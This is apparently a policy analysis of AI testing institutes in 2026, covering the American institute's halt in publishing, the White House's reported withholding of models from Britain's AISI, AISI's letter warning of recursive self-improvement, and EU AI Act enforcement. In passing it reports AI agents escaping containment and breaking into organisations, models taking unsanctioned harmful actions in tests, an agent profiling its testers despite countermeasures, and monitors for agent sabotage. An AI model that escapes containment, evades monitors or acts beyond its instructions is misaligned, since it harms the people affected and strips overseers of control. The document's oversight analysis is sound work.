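In late September Trump ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows. By early November the institute had adopted the term in its latest name, changing from CAISI to CAISSI. The order, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, defines the new term as covering exactly the same technologies as the old one, so the institute did not have to change its testing work to fit the new name.

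Trump's other creation that autumn, the Super Intelligence Force, could affect the institute more. This White House group, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, has 120 days to recommend how the government should respond to advanced AI. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and companies' reporting of breaches among the group's subjects. CAISSI already works on most of these. The group's charter allows the government to extend its work or transfer it elsewhere, so it could become a permanent rival or overseer of the institute.

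On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its two anonymous sources, both former officials, did not publicly identify the office, which may not be the Super Intelligence Force. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI. The evidence for this arrangement is therefore weaker than for the changes of director, which the Commerce Department partly confirmed.

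Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, said the wider turn towards national security favoured secrecy and executive discretion and overshadowed consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Others expected the institute's proximity to the President to bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

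CAISI had little money or influence. Transformer put its total funding for 2026 at about $15 million, including half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. Bills in Congress would have given it a firmer legal basis and somewhat more money. In July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, an initiative to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities, and NDTV noted that CAISI was not among the named participants. An institute in this position could gain a lot if someone in the White House read its results.

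By November there was no public example of the White House altering one of the institute's findings, and none of the hoped-for money had arrived. Britain's AISI has close ties to the Prime Minister but still published an awkward comparison of OpenAI's models in September, which suggests that closeness to a head of government does not by itself silence testers. However, the American institute had already stopped publishing when it was moving closer to the White House, so outsiders would have no reports to check for signs of interference.

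### Accountability without publication

Publication gives scientists most of their influence over a public institute. For example, an official who wants an American model released quickly might ask CAISI to describe the model's hacking ability as "in line with its rivals" and leave out that it took full control of the target in 20 of 41 tests. While the institute published reports, its staff could reply that Carnegie Mellon's researchers would run their own benchmark on the model as soon as it came out, and that a vague report would then embarrass everyone. Staff may still refuse to use the vague phrase in a private memo, but they can no longer argue that outside researchers would check it against their own results.

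Guston's mechanism depends on this kind of counter-pressure. Scientists can still decline to work at CAISI, and some staff have left. But researchers considering a job there can no longer judge the institute by its recent reports, so even this sanction is weaker than before.

Experts can also review secret work. The NSA employs hacking specialists who may well catch errors that a university scientist would miss, and the order allows officials to show assessments to outside researchers. But officials choose these researchers, and a reviewer bound by secrecy cannot tell the public when the government ignores a serious finding. This kind of review can improve a test without giving anyone outside the government a reason to trust it.

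The halt also weakened the institute's accountability to Congress, which votes its budget. Senator Budd's office had cited one of the institute's public reports as recently as June. Informal communication with the White House makes congressional oversight harder, because there may be no written instruction for a committee to request. If the Associated Press's sources are right, the White House gained influence over the institute, while scientists and legislators lost some.

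### What the government could still publish

Parts of these tests need to stay secret. A report that gives the prompts and steps a model used to break into a common type of network would give attackers instructions until someone fixes the weakness. Publishing the test questions also spoils them for later use. A developer that knew the NSA's exact threshold could tune a model to score just below it.

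Individually harmless facts can also be dangerous when combined. In 2026, the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office removed its reports from public view, including material that had been public for years. A Defense Department official explained that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of American military weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The same argument could apply to a long series of reports on which attacks work against which kinds of network.

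These arguments justify withholding prompts, tasks, thresholds and unrepaired flaws. The case for withholding a model's name, the dates of the test, the number of attempts, the state of the safeguards, and an overall score with its margin of error is much weaker. UK AISI and CAISI published most of this for Kimi K3. In November, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) published a report on Chinese AI models and put the sensitive material in a separate classified annex.

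Publishing only a score could tell criminals which model to use, but that danger is greatest for open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards. The July assessments revealed that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping. If the institutes could safely publish that, they could probably publish only a hacking score for an American model whose public version has its filters on. Protecting American developers' commercial secrets is a separate reason for caution, though an overall score would reveal few of them.

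Publication also lets outsiders challenge the government's claims. After CAISI reported in May that Chinese models were falling further behind, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* compared CAISI's chart with an independent index from the firm Artificial Analysis, in which the gap had stayed roughly constant. Readers could judge for themselves which set of tests was more convincing. An official who receives only a classified chart may never learn that another measurement gives a different result.

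Letting officials choose what to publish is risky, because they may want to hide failures as well as dangers. The Pentagon's testing office was legally required to put its annual reports online, but it moved them to a system that requires a Defense Department access card after the department cut the office's staff by about 74% and its budget by nearly 80%. CAISI's reports have even less protection, since no statute sets out the institute's responsibilities.

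## The withholding of American models from British testers in autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic released one of the most capable American models without giving it to AISI, whose director acknowledged in writing that it lacked the model. Later that month, the press reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold other new models from AISI. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head had reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing. The evidence for the request comes from unnamed officials, and British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond the first model.

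### A model for American organisations only

On 1 September Anthropic released two versions of one model. Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* quotes the company as saying that they differ only in their "levels of safeguards". Anyone could use Claude Fable 5.1, but Claude Mythos 5.1, which allows more work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, went only to vetted organisations. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's announcement, those organisations were all in the United States and the company was working with the US government to extend access to domestic and foreign partners.

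By 9 September the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic had not given AISI access to Mythos 5.1 for testing before its release. It was the first time AISI had been left out of the tests before an Anthropic release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, and British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies.

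Anthropic and AISI had worked closely until then. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September 2025 Anthropic described giving government researchers its systems at several stages of development, in versions the public never saw, along with internal security information. AISI had also tested Mythos 5 before its release in June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that when the US government let the company restore Mythos 5 at the end of June, after a temporary ban, it at first restored access only for a set of American organisations. AISI was running the model again in late July, so a restriction to American customers had not always kept it out. Anthropic gave no public reason for treating Mythos 5.1 differently.

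Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the newspaper's report at Prime Minister's Questions on 9 September. Andy Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and said it could also help keep people safe. The answer quoted in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* does not address the missing model. The Cabinet Office told journalists that AISI was still working with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week.

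AISI had already drawn criticism in Parliament over a separate matter. In July, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, had asked for a meeting about AI and the workforce. On 7 September, Byrne (2026) complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that AISI had taken almost two months to respond and had then offered a date when the committee's members would be away.

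AISI gave its account of the Mythos 5.1 refusal in a letter to Byrne that month. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes the letter as saying Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, also wrote that its relationships let it test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. This is a narrower claim than having access to every important model. De Zoete's quoted remarks confirm that AISI lacked Mythos 5.1, but not whether Anthropic or the US government had decided to withhold it.

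### The reported request

On 22 September Burnham met President Trump in New York. The same day, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico's sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek report that relays much of the article.

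An unnamed British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg on 25 September, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. In its public statement, the British government avoided the question and said that AISI continued to work closely with the US government and leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies declined to comment, and the White House did not reply to either outlet.

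Unnamed officials in both governments gave the same account of the request, so it very probably happened. It is less certain that the request is why Anthropic refused British testers access to Mythos 5.1. Politico wrote only that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. By October, LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* stated as fact that the request had led to the refusal. But nobody has published the date of the request, and if it came after 1 September, it cannot explain the refusal. The connection is plausible because Anthropic had said from the start that it was coordinating wider access with the US government.

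It is also unclear which later models AISI missed. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to the three models launched on 22 September. There is no public record of AISI asking for any of them and being turned down.

The White House had made similar requests before. In June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the same office and the White House's science office had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. In August, CNBC's sources claimed that the administration was deciding which organisations could use restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that the White House called participation "voluntary", but the sources disagreed.

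### The announcement of 12 October

Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, announced on 12 October that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", Google's new flagship. The Telegraph had already reported that the White House had changed its mind after he lobbied it. NDTV Profit, carrying a Bloomberg story, called this the reversal of a US policy, but Narayan said that the British government had worked with the US government and the developers to "retain" AISI's pre-release access to the most powerful models.

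That wording fits the government's earlier statements. The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Their silence is weak evidence that no wider loss occurred, because the government rarely discusses individual tests. When asked in a parliamentary question in January which developers gave AISI their newest models before release, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary on models being tested".

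AISI's access to Gemini 4 Argon also did not show that OpenAI or Anthropic, the only companies named in the September reports, had resumed sharing new models, because Gemini belongs to Google. According to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*, Google had planned to limit the model to vetted security experts, so AISI's access was still valuable. Better evidence of restored access came on 1 December, when AISI published results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Narayan did not say whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1.

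### How much AISI lost

The episode was narrower than some headlines suggested. On 28 September, four days after Politico's report, AISI published its account of GPT-6 Astra. AISI's follow-up experiments were still under way when OpenAI released the model on 3 September, so OpenAI probably kept cooperating afterwards. At the least, the White House request did not stop AISI from publishing what it had already learned about an American model.

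However, the Astra report does not show that AISI could get new models in late September, because AISI could have published the same results even if a developer had stopped supplying new models on 4 September. The documented loss is early access to one model from one company, for up to six weeks if access returned in October. If OpenAI and Anthropic both followed the reported request, AISI also missed the chance to test the 22 September models before launch.

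AISI could still use Fable 5.1, like any other customer. But the safeguards on the public version would block much of the work that AISI wanted to measure, and it was too late to influence those safeguards before release.

### The American case for going first

A model that is very good at hacking can find weaknesses in software used by hospitals, banks and power companies. If foreign testers have the model before American agencies have examined it, they may learn how to attack American systems before anyone has repaired them. The senior official gave Politico a similar reason, saying that the White House wanted the United States to review new models and secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners.

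AISI's work makes that concern more reasonable. Its testers use models with the filters off and record the attacks that succeed. Some of its staff come from British intelligence agencies, as The New York Times reported in May. An official in Washington could fairly regard early access for AISI as early access for another state, even if an allied one.

The accident in AISI's July tests might have been a further reason for caution, since Mythos 5 had carried out most of the unsanctioned actions. Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations afterwards and tightened its controls. According to Ticong, Anthropic later reported severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, compared with roughly 80% with Mythos 5. But neither Anthropic nor the White House publicly linked the accident to AISI's exclusion. The accident was also a reason to make test systems safer everywhere,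 since American companies had let agents escape from their own tests that summer.

These reasons justify a short delay much better than an open-ended one. The June executive order sets a 30-day limit, but reports of the September request mention no limit. The administration had also refused to publish its security framework, despite a letter from prominent organisations on the left and right (described in Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, 2026). AISI therefore had no public timetable to hold the American reviewers to.

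Delay can also make American systems less secure. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a member of the House of Lords saying in June that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Mythos and Fable 5 before their launch, including some that might expose instructions for making dangerous substances. An American agency might find the same faults, but a second team with different methods will probably find some that the first missed. If that team starts after the launch, the developer has to repair a model that people are already using.

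The official also said that having American agencies review models first had been "our policy with every new frontier model". The public record neither confirms nor disproves this. AISI tested Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra before their release, but American agencies may have finished reviewing each model first. Bloomberg described the request as a change of policy.

### Pressure through the companies

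In June, a minister answering peers' questions about AISI said it had early access to models because developers respected it very much. Respect probably did help, but by September developers deciding whether to send AISI a model also had to consider what the US government would do.

Anthropic knew from the June ban on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 how damaging a dispute with Washington could be. The ban applied only to foreign users, but Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone. A peer told the Lords that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic complied, but protested that governments should block models only through a fair and transparent process set out in law, and that this action did not meet that standard. ITPro reported that, to end the dispute, Anthropic offered the US government more early access.

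A company that had been through this would have found a White House request hard to refuse, even one with no legal force. Refusing AISI would disappoint a valued partner and bring some criticism in the British press, but refusing the White House might put the company's next release at risk. Anthropic's managers could have made the same choice even if they thought highly of AISI.

AISI's scientific reputation did not protect it either. The official's first explanation to Politico was "because they're American companies", which AISI could not address by doing better research. Its skill may even have counted against it, because good testers learn more about how to use a model in an attack. CAISI's staff knew AISI's work well, but they had little influence in Washington by then.

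Guston's model does not cover this kind of pressure, because it assumes that an organization answers to anyone who can punish it. AISI does not answer to the White House, which does not fund it, appoint its director or review its research. Yet the White House could apparently cut off AISI's supply of AI models by speaking to two companies, and it would not have to answer to the British public if AISI then missed a dangerous flaw.

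British scientists and ministers can impose sanctions on AISI, but these put no pressure on Washington. AISI needed ministers to negotiate with the White House because it could not do so as an equal.

Relying on ministers in this way creates a new risk to AISI's independence. If AISI had a report ready that would embarrass an American developer in the same week that Narayan was asking American officials to restore access, he would have an obvious reason to want it delayed. It is reassuring that AISI published the Astra report, with its unflattering comparison of OpenAI's models, while the talks were going on.

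### What Britain offered, and what Narayan conceded

The British government announced no concession in return for access. It argued publicly that AI risks "do not stop at national borders" and that no country could deal with them alone. Narayan credited talks at the United Nations and a meeting of AI developers hosted by King Charles at Dumfries House in Scotland. He also said Britain's long relationship with the United States was built on trust. The available accounts do not show which of these mattered, or whether the Americans had simply finished their review.

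Burnham's wider diplomacy may have made the task harder. He was presenting Britain as an "honest broker" that could help countries agree on one set of global principles for AI, with a leading role for AISI. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". An American official who shared that view might have thought that giving AISI early access would help a project the President opposed.

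AISI's most useful offer was probably its work. It had spent years finding faults that developers then repaired, and American users benefited from those repairs. This may have helped Narayan's case. If so, AISI's scientific standing helped restore access, even though it had not prevented the interruption.

Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models. But he conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that in his speech Narayan called this dependence a matter of democratic power as well as national security, because people cannot control technologies that their own government does not control.

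Narayan's longer-term answer was to build more AI technology in Britain. The government had already committed £500 million to investment in British AI companies and £1.1 billion to AI hardware. The minister in the Lords had said the aim was to produce technologies that "no one else can do without", which would give Britain something to bargain with. Lord Tarassenko, who advises the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, wanted Britain to train its own model and warned that the United States would restrict access again.

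A British model would give public services an alternative if an American one became unavailable, but it would not let AISI examine the next American model like Mythos. British hardware might give the UK bargaining power to secure that access, though probably not for years. Until then, AISI's early access to American models depends on the White House as well as the companies that make them.

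## The British institute's letter to the Prime Minister in November 2026

Seven weeks after Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models, its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Andy Burnham to warn that AI could become more capable faster than people learn to control it. Their four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) was dated 29 November. Burnham asked AISI to publish it the next day, and that afternoon he quoted it to MPs while calling for an international agreement on AI. The letter was largely about systems that nobody had built yet, whereas most of AISI's earlier public work had reported what existing models did in tests.

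### What the directors claimed

The directors' main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. AI companies already use their models to help make the next ones. The directors wrote that full self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They added that signs of it might appear only after it had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, citing Politico.

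They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that on the current course AI capabilities could outpace oversight and control. They stated more firmly that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence" they will be adequate for much more capable systems. The claim is that the techniques are unproven for such systems, not that they will fail.

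The conclusion, as Burnham read it out, includes no probability or date. People who put the chance of losing control at 5% and at 50% could both agree with it. By contrast, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. His estimate may be badly wrong, but it is specific enough for other researchers to dispute.

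Neither Reuters nor Downing Street attributed any policy recommendation to the letter. Both presented the proposals that followed as Burnham's own.

### How far outsiders can check the claims

AISI's best measurements are of hacking. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* linked Burnham's remarks to AISI's estimates of how quickly the length of hacking tasks that models can complete alone is growing. The revised estimate is that this length doubles every 4.7 months, which would make the tasks nearly six times longer in a year.

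Outside scientists can check part of this trend by running AISI's public software on released models, although the models' filters interfere. METR's separate measurements of task length are another partial check. The Attack Surface, a newsletter, reports that some analysts have found that task length in METR's results has doubled about every four months since 2024. It also warns that the trend is getting harder to measure because tasks that take people several days are hard to create. But a model that hacks well may still be poor at inventing a better way to train models, so neither trend shows how close self-improvement is.

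The AI Security Institute (AISI) has also measured the limits of current safety techniques in ways other than breaking safeguards. In April 2026, it reported an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated test environment. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. Other laboratories can try similar experiments on public systems.

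Some of AISI's evidence is more encouraging. Its testers took roughly 40 times longer to break newer safeguards, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology. But safeguards of this kind mainly stop people from misusing a model, so the result is little evidence of whether a developer could stay in control of a model that was acting against its instructions. The directors' claim about much more capable systems has to be a judgement, because nobody can test a technique on a system that does not exist.

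Outsiders have the most trouble checking how much AI already contributes to building AI, because the evidence is inside the companies. In a June essay, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation as *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. An auditor with access to Anthropic's records could confirm the count, but more code does not necessarily mean faster research. Anthropic also wrote that recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable.

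AISI talks to developers more than most scientists do, but as of May it received no information about how they train their top models. It may therefore have had to take the companies' word on this point too. Companies have a commercial interest in seeming close to a breakthrough. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister who wants a treaty on superintelligence, acknowledged in September that some people dismissed the warnings as "marketing hype" ahead of share sales.

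The last step, from AI that speeds up research to AI that people cannot control, is a matter of expert judgement, and experts disagree. *The Attack Surface* describes a set of interviews in which 12 of the 21 people who clearly addressed the question expected current trends to continue until AI could match the labour of human AI researchers. The interviewees disagreed mainly about whether, and how soon, improvements would compound into a runaway process. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues similarly find empirical support for rapid progress towards automated AI research, but think it less clear how much this would accelerate AI or cause severe risks. These views are more consistent with the directors' "highly uncertain" than with a confident forecast.

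The claim that signs may come late is especially hard to test because, if it is right, a year without signs is no evidence against the warning. Scientists could better assess the warning if developers regularly reported how much of the research behind each new model the previous model did without human help. Fist and colleagues want governments and the public to have more such information.

### The afternoon of 30 November

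Burnham gave evidence on Monday 30 November to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of other House of Commons committees. Downing Street published its own account, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), at 3.14 pm and the institute's letter ten minutes later. That evening it published a two-page letter from Burnham to the committee, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026).

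Burnham told MPs that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, and proposed four guardrails covering human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. Burnham wants G20 leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit in Manchester that November, though he said that waiting until then to act would be too late. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered AISI's expertise to developers and other countries. Before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, AISI is to publish details of new international standards for discussion.

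This greatly increased AISI's salience. In March, Narayan had said in a written answer, reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament, that many experts took seriously the possibility of losing control of advanced AI. By the end of November, the Prime Minister had read AISI's assessment of that possibility aloud to MPs.

The policy predated the letter, however. Burnham had promised on 22 September to make AI central to the G20 presidency and to seek global principles and standards, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). The directors dated their letter on a Sunday, and the guardrails and the Cabinet committee were ready by Monday afternoon, so officials had almost certainly prepared them beforehand. AISI may well have shaped the plans in earlier conversations. The Prime Minister's Office mentions talks with AISI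 "over recent days", but outsiders have no record of them.

Burnham also told MPs about a recent cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that had forced some of its services offline. He said AI tools had enabled it, although investigators had not yet established who was responsible. He added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* noted that he gave no breakdown. Reports could have risen because there were more attacks, or because victims had become better at recognising them.

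These are good reasons to repair government computers, but an attack on a ministry by people using existing tools is not evidence that AI will soon build itself. Anyone who heard about the attack and the letter in the same hour could easily have taken one as proof of the other.

### The case for publishing, and the case against

The strongest argument for publishing the letter is that later accounts dropped or weakened the directors' caveat about their uncertainty. To his credit, Burnham read the caveat out to MPs, but his office's written account left it out, as did ITPro's article the next day. AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* changed "highly uncertain" to "not certain". Because the letter is public, any reader can find the original wording. If AISI had advised Burnham in private, MPs would have had only his version. Americans had even less from their own institute,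 which had stopped publishing.

The directors also signed the letter themselves, whereas in 2025 Peter Kyle, then science secretary, wrote to Parliament about AISI's work in *Letter AI Security Institute*. By signing, the directors became answerable to other scientists for their assessment. If AI does not run out of control in the next few years, critics will be able to quote the warning against them, though the directors will be able to point to the caveat in reply.

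The opposing argument starts from the fact that Burnham decided whether and when to publish the letter. If the directors had written that fears of self-improvement were premature and that the G20 should concentrate on securing hospital computers, he could have kept the letter private. Readers do not know whether AISI has sent him other letters, or what was in them. An accurate letter can still mislead if the government publishes letters selectively, and this one served as an argument for the government's programme because it appeared on the same afternoon.

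AISI could also benefit from alarm about AI. The Budget had just put another £500 million towards testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The Prime Minister's Office did not say how much of this would go to AISI, but a government that is worried about AI has more reason to fund the people who test it. Forecasting could also damage AISI's reputation. Scientists trust its hacking results because it reports the number of attempts and the test's weaknesses. A forecast about future systems has no such details to examine, and if it proves wrong, some people will trust the hacking results less.

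Still, ministers cannot have enjoyed the letter's caveat that nobody knows whether safety techniques will keep up, since they are trying to spread AI through the public services. On balance, publishing the advice was better than keeping it private, because the caveat is now on the record, but publication doesn't answer the complaint about selection. A rule that AISI's formal advice to the Prime Minister must be published within a fixed period, with any security details removed, would do much more. Without such a rule, the best evidence of AISI's independence would be a published letter that criticised the Manchester Compact.

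### Informing a policy and designing one

AISI used to supply evidence and leave policy decisions to ministers. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* noted that AISI was careful in December 2025 not to present its *Frontier AI Trends Report* as policy recommendations. The government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* said the government would use the findings to "inform policy decisions".

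The letter, as Burnham and the press quoted it, stays within that arrangement, but the work on international standards may not. Suppose AISI tests a monitoring program meant to catch AI agents sabotaging their developer's code. If it reports that the monitor caught 92 of 100 attempts, it is informing policy. If it writes a procedure so that testers in Tokyo can repeat the experiment and count in the same way, its work is still mostly technical. But if it writes that developers must not use an agent unless the monitor catches at least 99, it has decided how much risk the public should bear in return for what the agent can do, which no experiment can determine. Guston's worry about politicians who let a laboratory's cut-off score settle such questions applies here.

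Each of the four guardrails raises both kinds of question.

| Guardrail | What testers can find out | What governments have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | How often models exceed their instructions, and how often monitors notice | What failure rate to accept, and whether to halt work that exceeds it |
| Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | Which facts would reveal a problem early | What developers must disclose, to whom and how fast |
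| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | What access a tester needs to detect a given fault | Who does the checking, who pays, and what follows a bad result |
| The public can be confident that AI is a force for good | How easily criminals can get around safeguards | Which uses count as good, and who should benefit |

AISI has experience of the third guardrail. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that spring, it found a general way around the safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version to confirm this, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Few organizations know better what a tester needs, but AISI is also an obvious candidate to do the checking, so it has an interest in how demanding the standard is. If it wrote the standard, tested models against it and then advised ministers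 on whether it was working, it would be judging its own work.

This overlap predates the letter. In August 2025, the previous government made Jade Leung, AISI's technology chief, the Prime Minister's AI adviser and announced that she would split her time between Downing Street and AISI (*Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser*, 2025). The adviser job included a policy goal, helping to position Britain as a leading nation in AI.

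Keeping AISI out of standard-setting would be a mistake. Diplomats working without testers might agree a rule that no laboratory can apply. Cash and colleagues found that bringing scientists and decision makers together can make information more useful. AISI could keep its role clear by publishing several possible standards, with estimates of what each would catch, miss and cost, and leaving ministers to choose in public. It would be harder to accuse AISI of designing the policy if anyone could see which options ministers had rejected.

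### Reactions and the G20

Some in industry thought Burnham had asked for too little. He asked developers to be transparent but announced no new legal duties for them. Stuart Harvey, the chief executive of a data company, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. In September, the UK Parliament had already published a letter asking the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

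Burnham had telephoned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the day before the date on the letter. Amodei had set out principles for AI legislation in an essay that month. According to IBTimes UK, they included audits, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of frontier development. The first two resemble Burnham's guardrails, none of which mentions pace. A developer had therefore gone further in public than the government, even though the government's own institute had just warned that control might not keep up.

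In their first reports, ITPro, Reuters and AP quoted no outside researcher on whether the directors' reasoning was sound. A warning can draw a lot of political attention in two days, before other scientists have had time to judge it.

The Compact's prospects depend heavily on the United States. Donald Trump had written in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. American delegates did not attend the 2025 G20 summit in Johannesburg or join its declaration, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*, although the United States planned to make AI a focus of the 2026 summit it was hosting. The G20's 2019 AI principles were not binding (Turobov 2025, *The G20’s Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*). Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups agreed on principles for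 each country to implement itself. Such a compact would have little effect on American developers unless the US government chose to apply it.

Other members may have a different objection. In Johannesburg, countries including South Africa, Brazil and India pressed for fair data governance and shared digital infrastructure, which Burnham's guardrails barely address. If AISI drafts the standards inside the British government and shows them to other governments only when they are finished, those governments may reasonably ask who chose the questions, as developing countries once asked of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

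The work could also affect AISI's testing, which depends on access to American models. That access had been in doubt only two months earlier, and AISI may put it at risk again if it publishes standards that the White House regards as a step towards worldwide regulation. AISI's staff will know this when they decide how strict to make the standards.

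## The European AI Office and proposals for access by law

The European Union requires by law some of what Britain and the United States obtain by agreement. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The rules cover any company, including American and Chinese ones, that offers such a model in the EU. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to punish a developer that refuses to cooperate, which neither AISI nor CAISI can do.

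### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office normally begins with a request for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. If the answers do not show whether the developer is complying, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It can then order the developer to correct faults and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the AI Office could recall models "in extreme cases", as Cornelißen reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

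Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with annual sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Refusing a request or blocking an evaluation is an offence in itself, as Stan noted in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The AI Office therefore doesn't have to prove that a model is dangerous to penalise a developer for withholding it.

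A separate regulation on procedure took effect on 10 August. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it covers how developers must give technical access to a model and how the Commission chooses independent experts and protects confidential information. Developers facing a fine can see the case file and reply in writing to preliminary findings. These terms are public, whereas the British memoranda omit most of these matters.

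Developers of the most advanced models must also report serious incidents and address risks of large-scale harm. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists loss of control, hacking, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights among these risks. Covering fundamental rights gives the AI Office a broader remit than AISI has had since dropping bias and discrimination from its list of concerns.

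### The first requests and the scientific panel

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date is more likely because 29 August was a Saturday and Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents developers.

One set of requests to developers of advanced models covered security, outside testing, and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, later said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms had received requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The requests were misleadingly titled "Simple request for information". A company can leave a simple request unanswered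 under the Act's rules for some other AI products, but a developer of general-purpose models risks a fine for not answering, according to Mondaq.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents about the incidents that summer in which their agents broke into other organisations. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office judged these documents insufficient. On 6 November the Office sent both companies more specific questions about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result.

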